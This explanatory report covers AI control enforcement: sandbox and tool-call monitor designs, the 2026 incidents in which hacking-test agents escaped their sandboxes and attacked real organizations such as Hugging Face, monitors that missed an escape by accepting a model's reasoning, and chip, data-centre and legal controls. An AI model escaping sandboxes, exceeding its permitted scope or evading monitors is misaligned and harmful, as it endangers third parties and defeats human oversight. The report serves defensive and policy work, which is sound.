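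The match won't be perfect because different chips, or the same chip handling a different mix of requests, can round numbers slightly differently, which occasionally changes a token. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, but too little tolerance fails machines that are running the model correctly, and too much lets small alterations pass.

Repeating every calculation would still take a lot of computing, so a company can check a random sample. If someone has altered 1% of answers, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered answer. Checks made after the answers have gone out are monitoring. To make them an enforcement point, the company would have to hold each answer until the verifier finished.

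Anthropic's 2026 prototype runs on its production inference and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company first called the project "provable inference" but changed the name because it concluded that there are several ways to gain high assurance about the tokens and that the old name suggested too narrow an approach.

While building the prototype, Anthropic also began signing all of its internal token traffic. Signing has caught one fault, which the company describes as extremely rare and benign. Signing can also reveal changes made to an answer after a classifier has read it. But like the signed records Guan proposes for API customers, it does not show which weights produced the answer.

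For now, this kind of checking mainly helps the company that does it. A verifier that repeats the calculation needs the weights, which the company has good reason not to give customers. An outside evaluator could run the verifier inside an attested environment without seeing the weights, but would depend on the same chips and firmware as before. Cryptographic methods can prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the weights, but for large models they require far more computing than the calculation itself.

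## Test sandboxes and the tools that agents can use

A safety classifier checks text, but an agent also acts on other systems through its tools. A sandbox around the agent's code can limit these actions, as can a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents in hacking tests had acted against real organizations on the internet. The tests ran without the usual classifiers, so containing the agents depended mainly on the sandbox and its network.

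### What each boundary can refuse

When an evaluator asks an agent to break into a practice website, the agent's code may run in a container. Containers on the same machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that core can expose all of them. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, so it usually isolates code better. A firewall checks each connection leaving the sandbox against a list of permitted destinations, regardless of why the agent is connecting.

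A tool-call monitor checks the instruction rather than the connection. The model names a tool and fills in the details, such as the recipient and text of an email. The program around the model, often called a harness, passes the call to the monitor, which compares it with a policy. The harness runs the tool if the policy permits the call and otherwise returns an error to the model.

The firewall can refuse a connection that a script opens on its own, but it can't distinguish an invoice from a stolen customer list if both go to a permitted address. The monitor can apply a rule about customer lists, but as *Kairos* points out, a monitor at this level covers only the actions that an agent declares. If the agent declares "run this script", the monitor never receives the connections that the script opens.

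### OpenAI: a flaw in a permitted service

OpenAI's test sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could connect to a shared internal service that supplied the ordinary software packages agents needed. In July, agents used a flaw in that service to reach the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

OpenAI had blocked the sandbox's direct route to the internet, but the sandbox could still reach the service, and the service could reach the internet. The service was therefore part of the sandbox's trusted computing base. It was not tamper-proof, and once agents could misuse it, they could bypass the network block. No one had verified the service either. It was another company's product, and the flaw was previously unknown.

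People had chances to intervene. After the June 27 alert, responders traced the activity to a hacking test but saw no need to stop it. Such alerts are hard to judge, because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. On July 5, after the package service had failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, replaced it with a rebuilt version, and closed the routes they had found. The tests resumed on July 7, and the next day agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the same service. The repair had fixed the known flaws but left the service where any new flaw could let agents reach the internet.

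Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until July 20, after another internal alert.

OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the June alert came two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it. An earlier alert helps only if someone acts on it or the system stops the run automatically.

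### Anthropic: a path left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. All three incidents involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation partner. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

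The network boundary failed the non-bypassable criterion because the block that both companies believed was in place did not exist. This was the easiest of the three failures to find in advance, because opening any outside web page from inside the environment would have revealed it.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but nobody noticed any of them until Anthropic's review in late July. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had detected anything. Hugging Face had detected its intruder, but an evaluator can't count on affected organizations to report that an agent has reached systems outside its sandbox.

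The first review covered only runs that Anthropic believed could have had internet access. Like the sandbox, it relied on a mistaken belief about which environments were connected. In August, the company found other runs that had access. These included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million it flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

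One of the models stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real. When Anthropic later reran that model from the same point in the transcript, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the target organization was lucky that it stopped the first time.

### The UK AI Security Institute: access without limits

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions, however, were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

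The sandbox separated the agents from the institute's own systems, as its designers intended, and no agent tried to break out. But the institute also had an unwritten limit on what agents should do online. No component enforced that limit, and the agents were not specifically told to observe it. Anderson's criteria cannot be applied to this limit because there was no enforcement mechanism to assess.

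On July 28, three days after the behavior began, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and the enforcement point that stopped it was the project's own code review, where a human maintainer refused to approve the code. The institute acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

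The institute already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. It had allowed open access here because the risk seemed acceptable with earlier models, and it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

A list of permitted sites alone would not have enforced the limit, because a site that supplies tools may also accept messages and code changes. A proxy that inspects each request could allow downloads and block posts. The institute is now building fine-grained controls into these tests, and staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

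### Repairing the network boundary

Anthropic admits that it relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Its new rules for partners start with a hardened sandbox that has no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model's API, and the API keys should stay outside the sandbox. If a test needs wider access, Anthropic and the partner first have to check whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its scope.

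OpenAI is restricting its research clusters to approved network destinations. It also bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet through another system ("transitive" access). These workloads may still use a cached internet service for specific tasks, so that service now needs the scrutiny that the package service should have had. OpenAI has removed the package service from these sandboxes and is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining services.

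OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. If an agent takes over its own machine, the cluster's firewall should still block unauthorized connections. The layers help only if they can fail separately. If one administrator account can edit both, or one mistaken template configures both, a single error can disable both.

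Software running inside a network boundary must also be unable to change that boundary. Cloud software can often create connections and change firewall rules through the same control system that starts its machines. A compromised service with access to that system could create its own outbound route, so OpenAI is adding controls that prevent workloads and services from changing their own boundaries or creating new routes out.

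A sandbox boundary that works today may fail later. OpenAI notes that security gaps can result from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, and it is building tools that use its own models to keep testing the boundary. Anthropic asks partners to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox before each series of runs, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

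Partners should also confirm that each task can be solved within the permitted scope, because an agent given an impossible task tends to look for other routes. The UK institute had a related problem in some of its runs, where a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task.

The main repairs would have helped in different cases:

| Repair | OpenAI | Anthropic's partner | UK AI Security Institute |
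|---|---|---|---|
| No outbound access by default | Not by itself, because the package service was a permitted connection | Yes | Only for sites the task did not need |
| A second, independent network layer | Probably, if it also confined the package service | Yes, unless it had the same mistake | No, because both layers would have permitted the access |
| A check before each evaluation | Only if it found the flaw | Yes | No, because the access was intended |
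| A classifier that blocks the call | Possibly | Yes, in Anthropic's later tests | Possibly, if it knew the test's limits |

These repairs have not ended the escapes. OpenAI's next one came on September 20, less than a month after its technical report described the new architecture.

### Blocking a call and ending the task

Anthropic's classifier for test environments checks for aggressive probing of the sandbox, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags a tool call, the system blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The UK institute is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test.

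Ending the task matters because an agent that receives only a refusal can try something else. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier denies dangerous actions but lets the agent continue. Anthropic tested this mode on the first three incidents and found that it would have stopped two but mostly failed to block the third. The new blocking classifier caught the behavior reliably, though the comparison somewhat favors it because Anthropic built it after learning of the incidents.

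Ending a task on a false alarm can waste hours of work. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a false alarm near the end of a long run could waste more than a day. An evaluator might reasonably accept that loss in a hacking test, but a customer whose agent is preparing accounts probably would not.

The classifier also has to rely on the agent it is judging for much of its evidence. Anthropic tested another set of monitors that read the model's chain of thought after a run. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation and could not harm anyone. Nothing suggests the model wrote that reasoning to fool them. A firewall would have blocked the same connections regardless of what the model wrote about them.

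### Monitors that judge a call by its history

Some researchers have built tool-call monitors that apply fixed rules instead of asking another model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) describes one called FORGE. In its example, an agent has to summarize a vendor's document that contains a hidden instruction to email internal data to a stranger. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file and tries to send an email. Sending an email is normally harmless, so the monitor has to base its decision on what led to this one.

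FORGE records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event that may depend on it. For a proposed action a, the policy contains the rule

Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a).

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. The label for secrets spreads the same way. FORGE blocks the proposed email because it depends on both the vendor's document and the confidential file. An email based only on the vendor's document would not break this rule.

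Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the policy denies will never run, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the recorded facts match what happened. FORGE attaches its checks to particular places in the agent software, such as the point where the software runs tools, so the guarantee depends on someone having found every such place. If the graph is missing an arrow, a dangerous email can also look unconnected to the secret file.

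In tests of FORGE, an agent with only a written instruction not to leak data leaked it in all five attack trials. With FORGE, it leaked nothing in any of three configurations. On AgentDojo, a larger benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks, adding FORGE cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. The remaining attacks do not necessarily contradict FORGE's guarantee, which covers only what the policy forbids. Adding FORGE also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a stricter information-flow policy, it completed only 33.2%, so FORGE's rules were much less disruptive, but a company would still notice the loss.

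Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, claims all three of Anderson's properties for a monitor called ARM, which sits between the agent and its tools. ARM assigns each piece of data one of five trust levels. Descriptions supplied by tools are at the bottom, and the operator's instructions are at the top. The trust in a call c is the lowest level among all the data in its history:

trust(c) = min τ(u), taken over every data item u that c depends on,

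where τ(u) is the trust level of u. If an agent summarizes an untrusted email, reformats the summary and sends it on, the last step still has the trust level of the original email. ARM refuses calls below a set level.

ARM also accounts for its own refusals, because a refusal can reveal something, such as the existence of a protected file. It treats the next call as possibly influenced by the refusal and blocks it too. Chinaei accepts that this will stop some harmless calls. As the paper describes the rule, the second refusal could block the call after it, so an operator would need some way to limit the chain. Chinaei suggests a configurable time window as one refinement.

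Verifiability has the best support of the three claims. The enforcement code is about 910 lines long and its decisions follow fixed rules, although it also relies on outside software such as a graph library. To prevent tampering, ARM runs in a separate process from the model, and the agent cannot change its permissions. The claim that ARM checks every call assumes that there is "no alternative path" to the tools. That is reasonable if each tool does one narrow thing, but a tool that runs arbitrary commands may be able to open its own connections. Chinaei tested ARM on three scenarios, each designed to test one feature. ARM blocked all three, while a simpler version blocked none. These tests show that the features work, but they give little evidence of how often ARM would interrupt ordinary tasks.

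*Agenra* (2026) presents a monitor whose core comes with computer-checked proofs, and states what the proofs do not cover. The paper assumes that nobody can modify the monitor or the path from the monitor to the tools. If a compromised directory returns the wrong address, the monitor can follow its lookup rule correctly and still approve a message to the wrong person. The monitor also cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy. Even a perfect monitor could not have enforced the UK institute's limit on internet use, because the institute had not written it down.

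### Checking what a command does

A monitor does not have to rely on vague declarations if it checks what a command does as it runs. *Tether* runs a terminal command on top of a copy-on-write layer, which directs changes to a separate copy of the files. It watches the command's requests to the operating system and routes outgoing network requests through a local proxy. It translates these requests into a list of simple actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file, and applies the policy to them.

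One of the proofs for *Tether* shows that required policies are non-bypassable, meaning that the policy engine always takes every required rule into account when it combines its rules. The proof does not cover whether every command reaches the engine, because that depends on the sandbox and the proxy.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) also checks requests to the operating system. It uses a prepared profile to decide familiar requests and a language model to judge whether each of the others is necessary and safe for the task. This lets the system block one harmful request inside a script while the rest of the script continues. This design also brings back the weaknesses of using a language model as a guard. The system reuses each decision for the rest of the run and can extend an approval from one file to its whole folder. That saves time, but one mistaken approval may then cover many files, and Saltzer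 and Schroeder were skeptical of this kind of shortcut.

The monitor in *Kairos* sits outside the sandbox and receives everything that enters or leaves it. It works whichever tool the agent uses, as long as the isolation layer exposes no other channel. OpenAI's July incident shows how hard it is to establish that no other channel exists. Moving the check from the tool to the operating system or the sandbox boundary reduces the number of routes that someone has to list, but doesn't remove the need to list them.

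### An audit of agent defenses

In October 2026, *Ring-0 by Default* used Anderson's criteria to grade eleven kinds of agent defense. Four work through the model's input or its training to follow some instructions over others, and none of these was tamper-proof or verifiable. The other seven work outside the model, and all passed as non-bypassable and tamper-proof. Only three of these also passed fully as verifiable: languages for writing constraints on agents, formal policy enforcement (the approach FORGE takes) and sandboxes on the host machine.

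The audit gives sandboxes full marks despite the summer's incidents because its criteria test a mechanism, not a whole system. A virtual machine can isolate its contents well and still be allowed to connect to a flawed service. A company can learn from the grade which kinds of defense can work, but not whether its own installation does.

The researchers also tested three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, in sealed containers. In some tests they replaced the model with a script that issued tool calls, which showed whether the software would block an action regardless of how a model behaved.

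The researchers found that checks applied to individual tools, not to the whole process. Gemini CLI's file tool, for example, blocked writes outside the project folder, but the command-line tool could still write there. With a real model in control, the file was written there in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. In its most permissive mode, each agent could also edit its own settings file, although the researchers did not test whether the agent would then adopt the changes. OpenAI is trying to rule out a similar weakness by preventing workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

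Claude Code and Codex CLI can use a language model as a monitor to approve actions. In tests, each monitor received five kinds of failed reply, such as an empty answer or a dropped connection. Both monitors failed closed, blocking the action in all ten combinations, though only after one to three minutes of retries. This is good evidence about how the monitors behave when they break, but the tests did not include attempts to deceive a working monitor into approving something harmful.

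The tests covered particular versions of the three products, running unattended with one model, and later versions may behave differently. Most of the audit's broader judgments rest on documentation and argument. The finding about file writes still gives any company a simple test to run on its own agents. If one tool blocks an action, the tester can check whether the agent's other tools block it too.

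### Fewer attempts are not a boundary

After the July incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how readily a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during a hacking evaluation. With ChatGPT's harness and system prompt, this tendency "can drop over 100x" without any change to the network.

It still only makes attacks less frequent. If a model attacked its surroundings in 1% of 141,006 runs, the number that Anthropic first reviewed, a hundredfold reduction would leave about 14 attacks. As far as this measurement shows, neither the prompt nor the harness would block any of them. OpenAI also offers an "auto-review" mode, which is an enforcement point because a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions and can block them. It is fallible, but in preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

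Newer models can also make fewer escape attempts. In simulated tasks that an agent could not complete without probing or breaking its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. But Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around controls during Anthropic's internal use, so finding no attempts in one set of tests does not rule them out elsewhere.

Reducing attempts is worthwhile because real sandboxes have undiscovered flaws, and each attempt is another chance to find one. At OpenAI, though, agents in separate runs were exchanging messages through the package service, so whatever one agent discovered could help the others.

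## Controls outside the company: chips, data centres and law

Every control described so far belongs to the company it restrains, so the chief executive can order it changed. Outsiders such as chipmakers, data center operators and governments could instead hold part of a control.

### A pause rule that its owner could rewrite

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that binding Anthropic alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

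Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the same reason in more detail. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) also described practical problems. Its capability thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished only after stronger models had arrived. US politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Some later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone, since RAND had called its highest security level "currently not possible".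 Anthropic could have formally kept the old promise by defining those safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

The competitive argument has some force, because one company's pause stops only its own models. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would set the company back. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

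Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, every competitor with such a model can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. The policy promises no delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless, which is the case the company says it worries about.

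Under the policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions after February's. Frequent revision doesn't show that a policy is getting weaker, but the pause rule was not tamper-proof, because the people it was supposed to restrain could replace it by following their own procedure.

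Anthropic seems aware of the problem. It recommends that once AI can automate top-level research, companies adopt controls that limit even their chief executive's ability to get around the rules on internal use. However, this is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

Other companies have promised less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared twelve companies' policies before the February revision and gave Anthropic the highest score, 34%. Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development and did not make clear who could veto a decision.

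Leaders can also use their discretion to tighten controls. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. These restrictions last as long as the company's leaders want them to.

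### Limits on what a chip will compute

A chip could block computations that its owner wants to run. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) combine proposals of this kind into a plan for halting large training runs worldwide. They argue for building this "pause button" but acknowledge that some of its parts, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready.

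One of these parts is offline licensing. The chip keeps a count in protected memory of the operations it may still perform. A licensing body signs a message that names the chip and grants it more operations. The chip verifies the signature with a stored public key and increases the count. When the count reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops. The chip needs no network connection, because the owner can deliver the message on a disk.

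Whoever holds the signing key controls the chip. If the chipmaker holds it, a government can use the key only through the chipmaker. If the government holds it, every buyer depends on that government. A chip could require signatures from both, like the two-key lock that Saltzer and Schroeder describe.

Licensing each chip separately does not limit the total computation in a training run, because 10,000 chips each licensed for 2.6 × 10^21 operations could together perform 2.6 × 10^25. To limit the run, the licensing body would have to know which chips work together, or the chips would have to block fast connections outside a small fixed group. Training a dangerous model also involves much the same arithmetic as training a harmless one, so a chip cannot enforce a rule about purpose.

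James Petrie, who published a design for offline licensing in 2024, estimated that some existing chips could support it within a year through an update to their built-in software. Public documentation suggested that Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, had the necessary security features. Petrie accepted that someone with physical access to a chip might defeat this version, though doing so reliably across thousands of chips could be difficult. A hardware version would be stronger but would cover only chips made after the redesign.

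The main drawback of operating a licensing system that fails closed is probably the risk of stopping legitimate work along with forbidden training runs. At a hypothetical rental price of $2 per chip per hour, a licensing error that idled 10,000 chips for a day would waste $480,000, and some of those chips might be serving a hospital.

### Locking a model to approved chips

In model locking, the owner encrypts the weights so that only approved chips can decrypt them and a stolen copy cannot run on other hardware. A chip proves its identity through remote attestation, and the owner then sends it the decryption key in a form that only that chip can use.

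If only the company holds the model key, the lock protects the model from thieves but does not restrain the company's leaders, who can approve any chip they like. To restrain them, an outside body would have to hold part of the key. That body could then, for example, refuse to let the company run the model in a new data centre until an auditor had inspected the site.

Thiergart and colleagues found that current chips are not ready for this. The drawbacks would include the redesign, slower recovery when a chip fails, and dependence on whoever keeps the keys. Locking also has no effect on weights that someone has already published unencrypted.

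### Checking where a chip is

Location verification uses the speed of light. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Because a signal travels at most 300 kilometers per millisecond, a chip that answers after t milliseconds can be no farther away than

d = 300 × t / 2 kilometers.

If a server in Tokyo gets an answer from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometers, which rules out mainland China. Adding equipment along the route can only make the answer later, so it can't make a distant chip look close. But a slow answer proves little, because the chip might be far away or just have a poor connection. The method depends on the signing key staying inside the chip.

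Location verification is the most mature of the three hardware proposals. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. The chips don't need to be redesigned, so the direct costs are mostly servers, software and support. Location verification also reduces privacy for customers who don't want a manufacturer or a foreign government to know where their machines are.

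A location check only produces a record unless another component acts on it. The check would become an enforcement point if the chip's license depended on a recent answer from a permitted country. Nvidia opposes remote shutdown features. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building "kill switches" into chips would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. That objection is strongest against a single key that works on every chip. A license specific to one chip limits the damage from one forged message, but anyone who stole the signing key could still issue unlimited licenses.

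### Smuggling and the chips already sold

US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smuggling shows that many chips can still get through. The seller checks the buyer and, where necessary, the government approves a license. After that, the buyer can pass the chips on to someone else, and nothing in current chips prevents them from working in a restricted country.

In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Court cases provide firmer but narrower evidence. In one case announced in December 2025, US prosecutors said a network had illegally exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

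If the 140,000 chips could each perform 10^15 operations per second and ran in one cluster at 40% of that speed, they could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 30 days. The chips were probably scattered and of mixed quality, but a control that misses a small share of worldwide sales can still miss enough chips for a very large training run.

Nvidia's account of chip smuggling has changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its AI chips. In Senate testimony on December 3, 2026, according to PBS News, he accepted that people were smuggling computers containing them. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by the company. Chips can be smuggled without wrongdoing by the chipmaker, because a later owner can break the law even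 if the chipmaker checked every direct buyer correctly.

Location checks would help with future chips and with existing chips whose owners agree to update the software, which smugglers have no reason to do. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore combine checks inside chips with a worldwide registry and records of each change of ownership. Even if governments agreed on such a registry today, they would still have to find millions of older chips or wait for them to become obsolete.

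### The owner of the data center

A computing provider can also refuse to rent chips to an AI company. Ansari describes proposals for governments to require these providers to identify their customers, keep records and enforce rules. These requirements are easier to apply to training than to serving a model, because a large training run involves one identifiable customer for weeks, whereas a deployed model receives enormous numbers of small automated requests.

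A provider can cut off a customer's machines without help from the customer's staff, but it may have little reason to do so voluntarily. Amazon and Google sell computing to Anthropic and have also invested in it, so a refusal would hurt their own interests. AI companies, including Anthropic, are also building their own data centers, where no outside provider could cut them off. A legal duty on providers would not cover those sites unless it also applied to companies that supply their own computing.

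### Counting the operations in a training run

Regulators can't examine every model, so several have used the amount of computation in training to decide which ones deserve attention. For a common kind of language model, a good approximation is

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters, the learned numbers in the weights, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 arises because, for each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four when the training program works out how to adjust it.

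Suppose a model has 2 × 10^11 parameters and trains on 2 × 10^13 tokens. Its total is

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

This is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25, so EU law presumes that the model poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. It is below the threshold of 10^26 in California's law, so that state's special rules do not apply. A US executive order that the Trump administration revoked also used 10^26. A company may exceed both thresholds if it does what the law then requires.

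A developer can estimate C before training starts, and two people with the same figures will get the same answer. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer C as a first trigger to tests of dangerous abilities, because those tests can find only the dangers someone thought to look for.

The count misses a lot, though. Besides fine-tuning of existing models, Ansari points to capability that comes from computation after training, such as when a model works through a problem many times before answering. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24 if the model does more work per question. The EU threshold excludes that work, as well as the tools that turn a model into an agent.

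A fixed computation threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve, because a newer model below the threshold can match an older one above it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts review the threshold regularly and lower it when models reach the same test scores with less computation. The European Commission can already change the EU's threshold without a new law. Even with updates, the amount of computation is more useful for choosing which models to examine than for deciding whether to allow them.

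### Reporting duties and powers to block

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcement to collecting income tax. An employer can withhold the tax before paying the worker, or the tax office can collect it later. Most AI law so far works the second way.

| Rule | What it requires | Can the government block a model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, answer the Commission's questions | Yes, from the EU market |
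| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | No, only fine the company |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | No, only fine the company |
| White House accord | Form a safety team and hire outside auditors | No, the commitments are voluntary |
| US export controls | Obtain permission for restricted exports | Yes, for foreign users |

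The European Commission has the broadest of these powers over model safety. According to The Next Web, it has been able since August 2, 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the escapes from test environments.

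Those investigations may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers told The Next Web that this exemption puts the tests outside the law. Ansari cites a legal analysis under which the Act covers systems a company uses internally, with only narrow exceptions. OpenAI's escaped agents ran on unreleased research models, so if the broader reading of the exemption is correct, the Commission can keep a dangerous model off the market but has no authority over the stage at which these incidents happened.

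California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. For a hypothetical company with $30 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about 18 minutes of sales, while an EU fine of 3% of revenue would be $900 million. A company can also revise its framework, as long as it publishes and explains the change. The law therefore makes it risky for a company to weaken its commitments silently, but its leadership can still do so publicly. Anthropic keeps a separate document for complying with such laws, so its February revision did not automatically change its legal duties.

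New York's law is similar. The bill the legislature first passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law relies on publication and reporting.

President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor with good access can find problems that employees have missed or kept quiet about. But an audit is monitoring rather than enforcement unless a release or training run has to wait for the auditor's approval.

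Anthropic's existing rules for outside reviewers have the same limit. A reviewer of its risk reports may publish disagreements, including criticism of the company, but the chief executive and safety officer normally decide whether to proceed. The board and the trust must also approve if the argument for proceeding depends heavily on other companies being just as dangerous.

### The June order

The US government has already used an export law to block access to AI models. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation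 in the use of export controls on AI models.

The order took effect within hours, and Anthropic's leadership could not overrule it. But the government could not close the gateway itself and relied on Anthropic to do it. A legal order can bind a chief executive where an internal rule can't, but it still has to be carried out through a component that usually belongs to the company.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes that the US government could already, with little preparation, require companies to slow frontier development. The events of June make this more plausible, at least for orders that companies choose to obey. But outsiders can tell whether a company has stopped selling a model much more easily than whether it has stopped research on the next one.

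### Proposals for a power to stop training

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law that would act earlier. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. The government could also block risky training. Once a company had a much stronger model, it would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. The aim is to prevent AI from improving itself faster than people can check the results.

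The waiting period is a safety property in Schneider's sense, since using the model for research on day 20 is a violation that nothing later can repair. A company could enforce the wait by having its internal serving system refuse research requests to the new model. Evaluators inside the company could check that there was no other way to use the model for research. They would also need an agreed test for when a model is "much stronger", or the company could avoid the wait by describing each model as a small improvement. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which Parekh, relaying Reuters, notes is far shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. The company's fear of falling behind competitors would explain the difference, and is also the best argument for a rule that binds every company.

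David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means that an industry shapes regulation to protect itself, for example by supporting tests that only large companies can afford. Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that Anthropic had been accused of this before for supporting regulation. The concern is reasonable for the fixed costs of audits and paperwork, and Anthropic's own policy recommends sparing smaller developers from unnecessary burdens. It applies less to the waiting period, which would start with whichever company first reached a new level.

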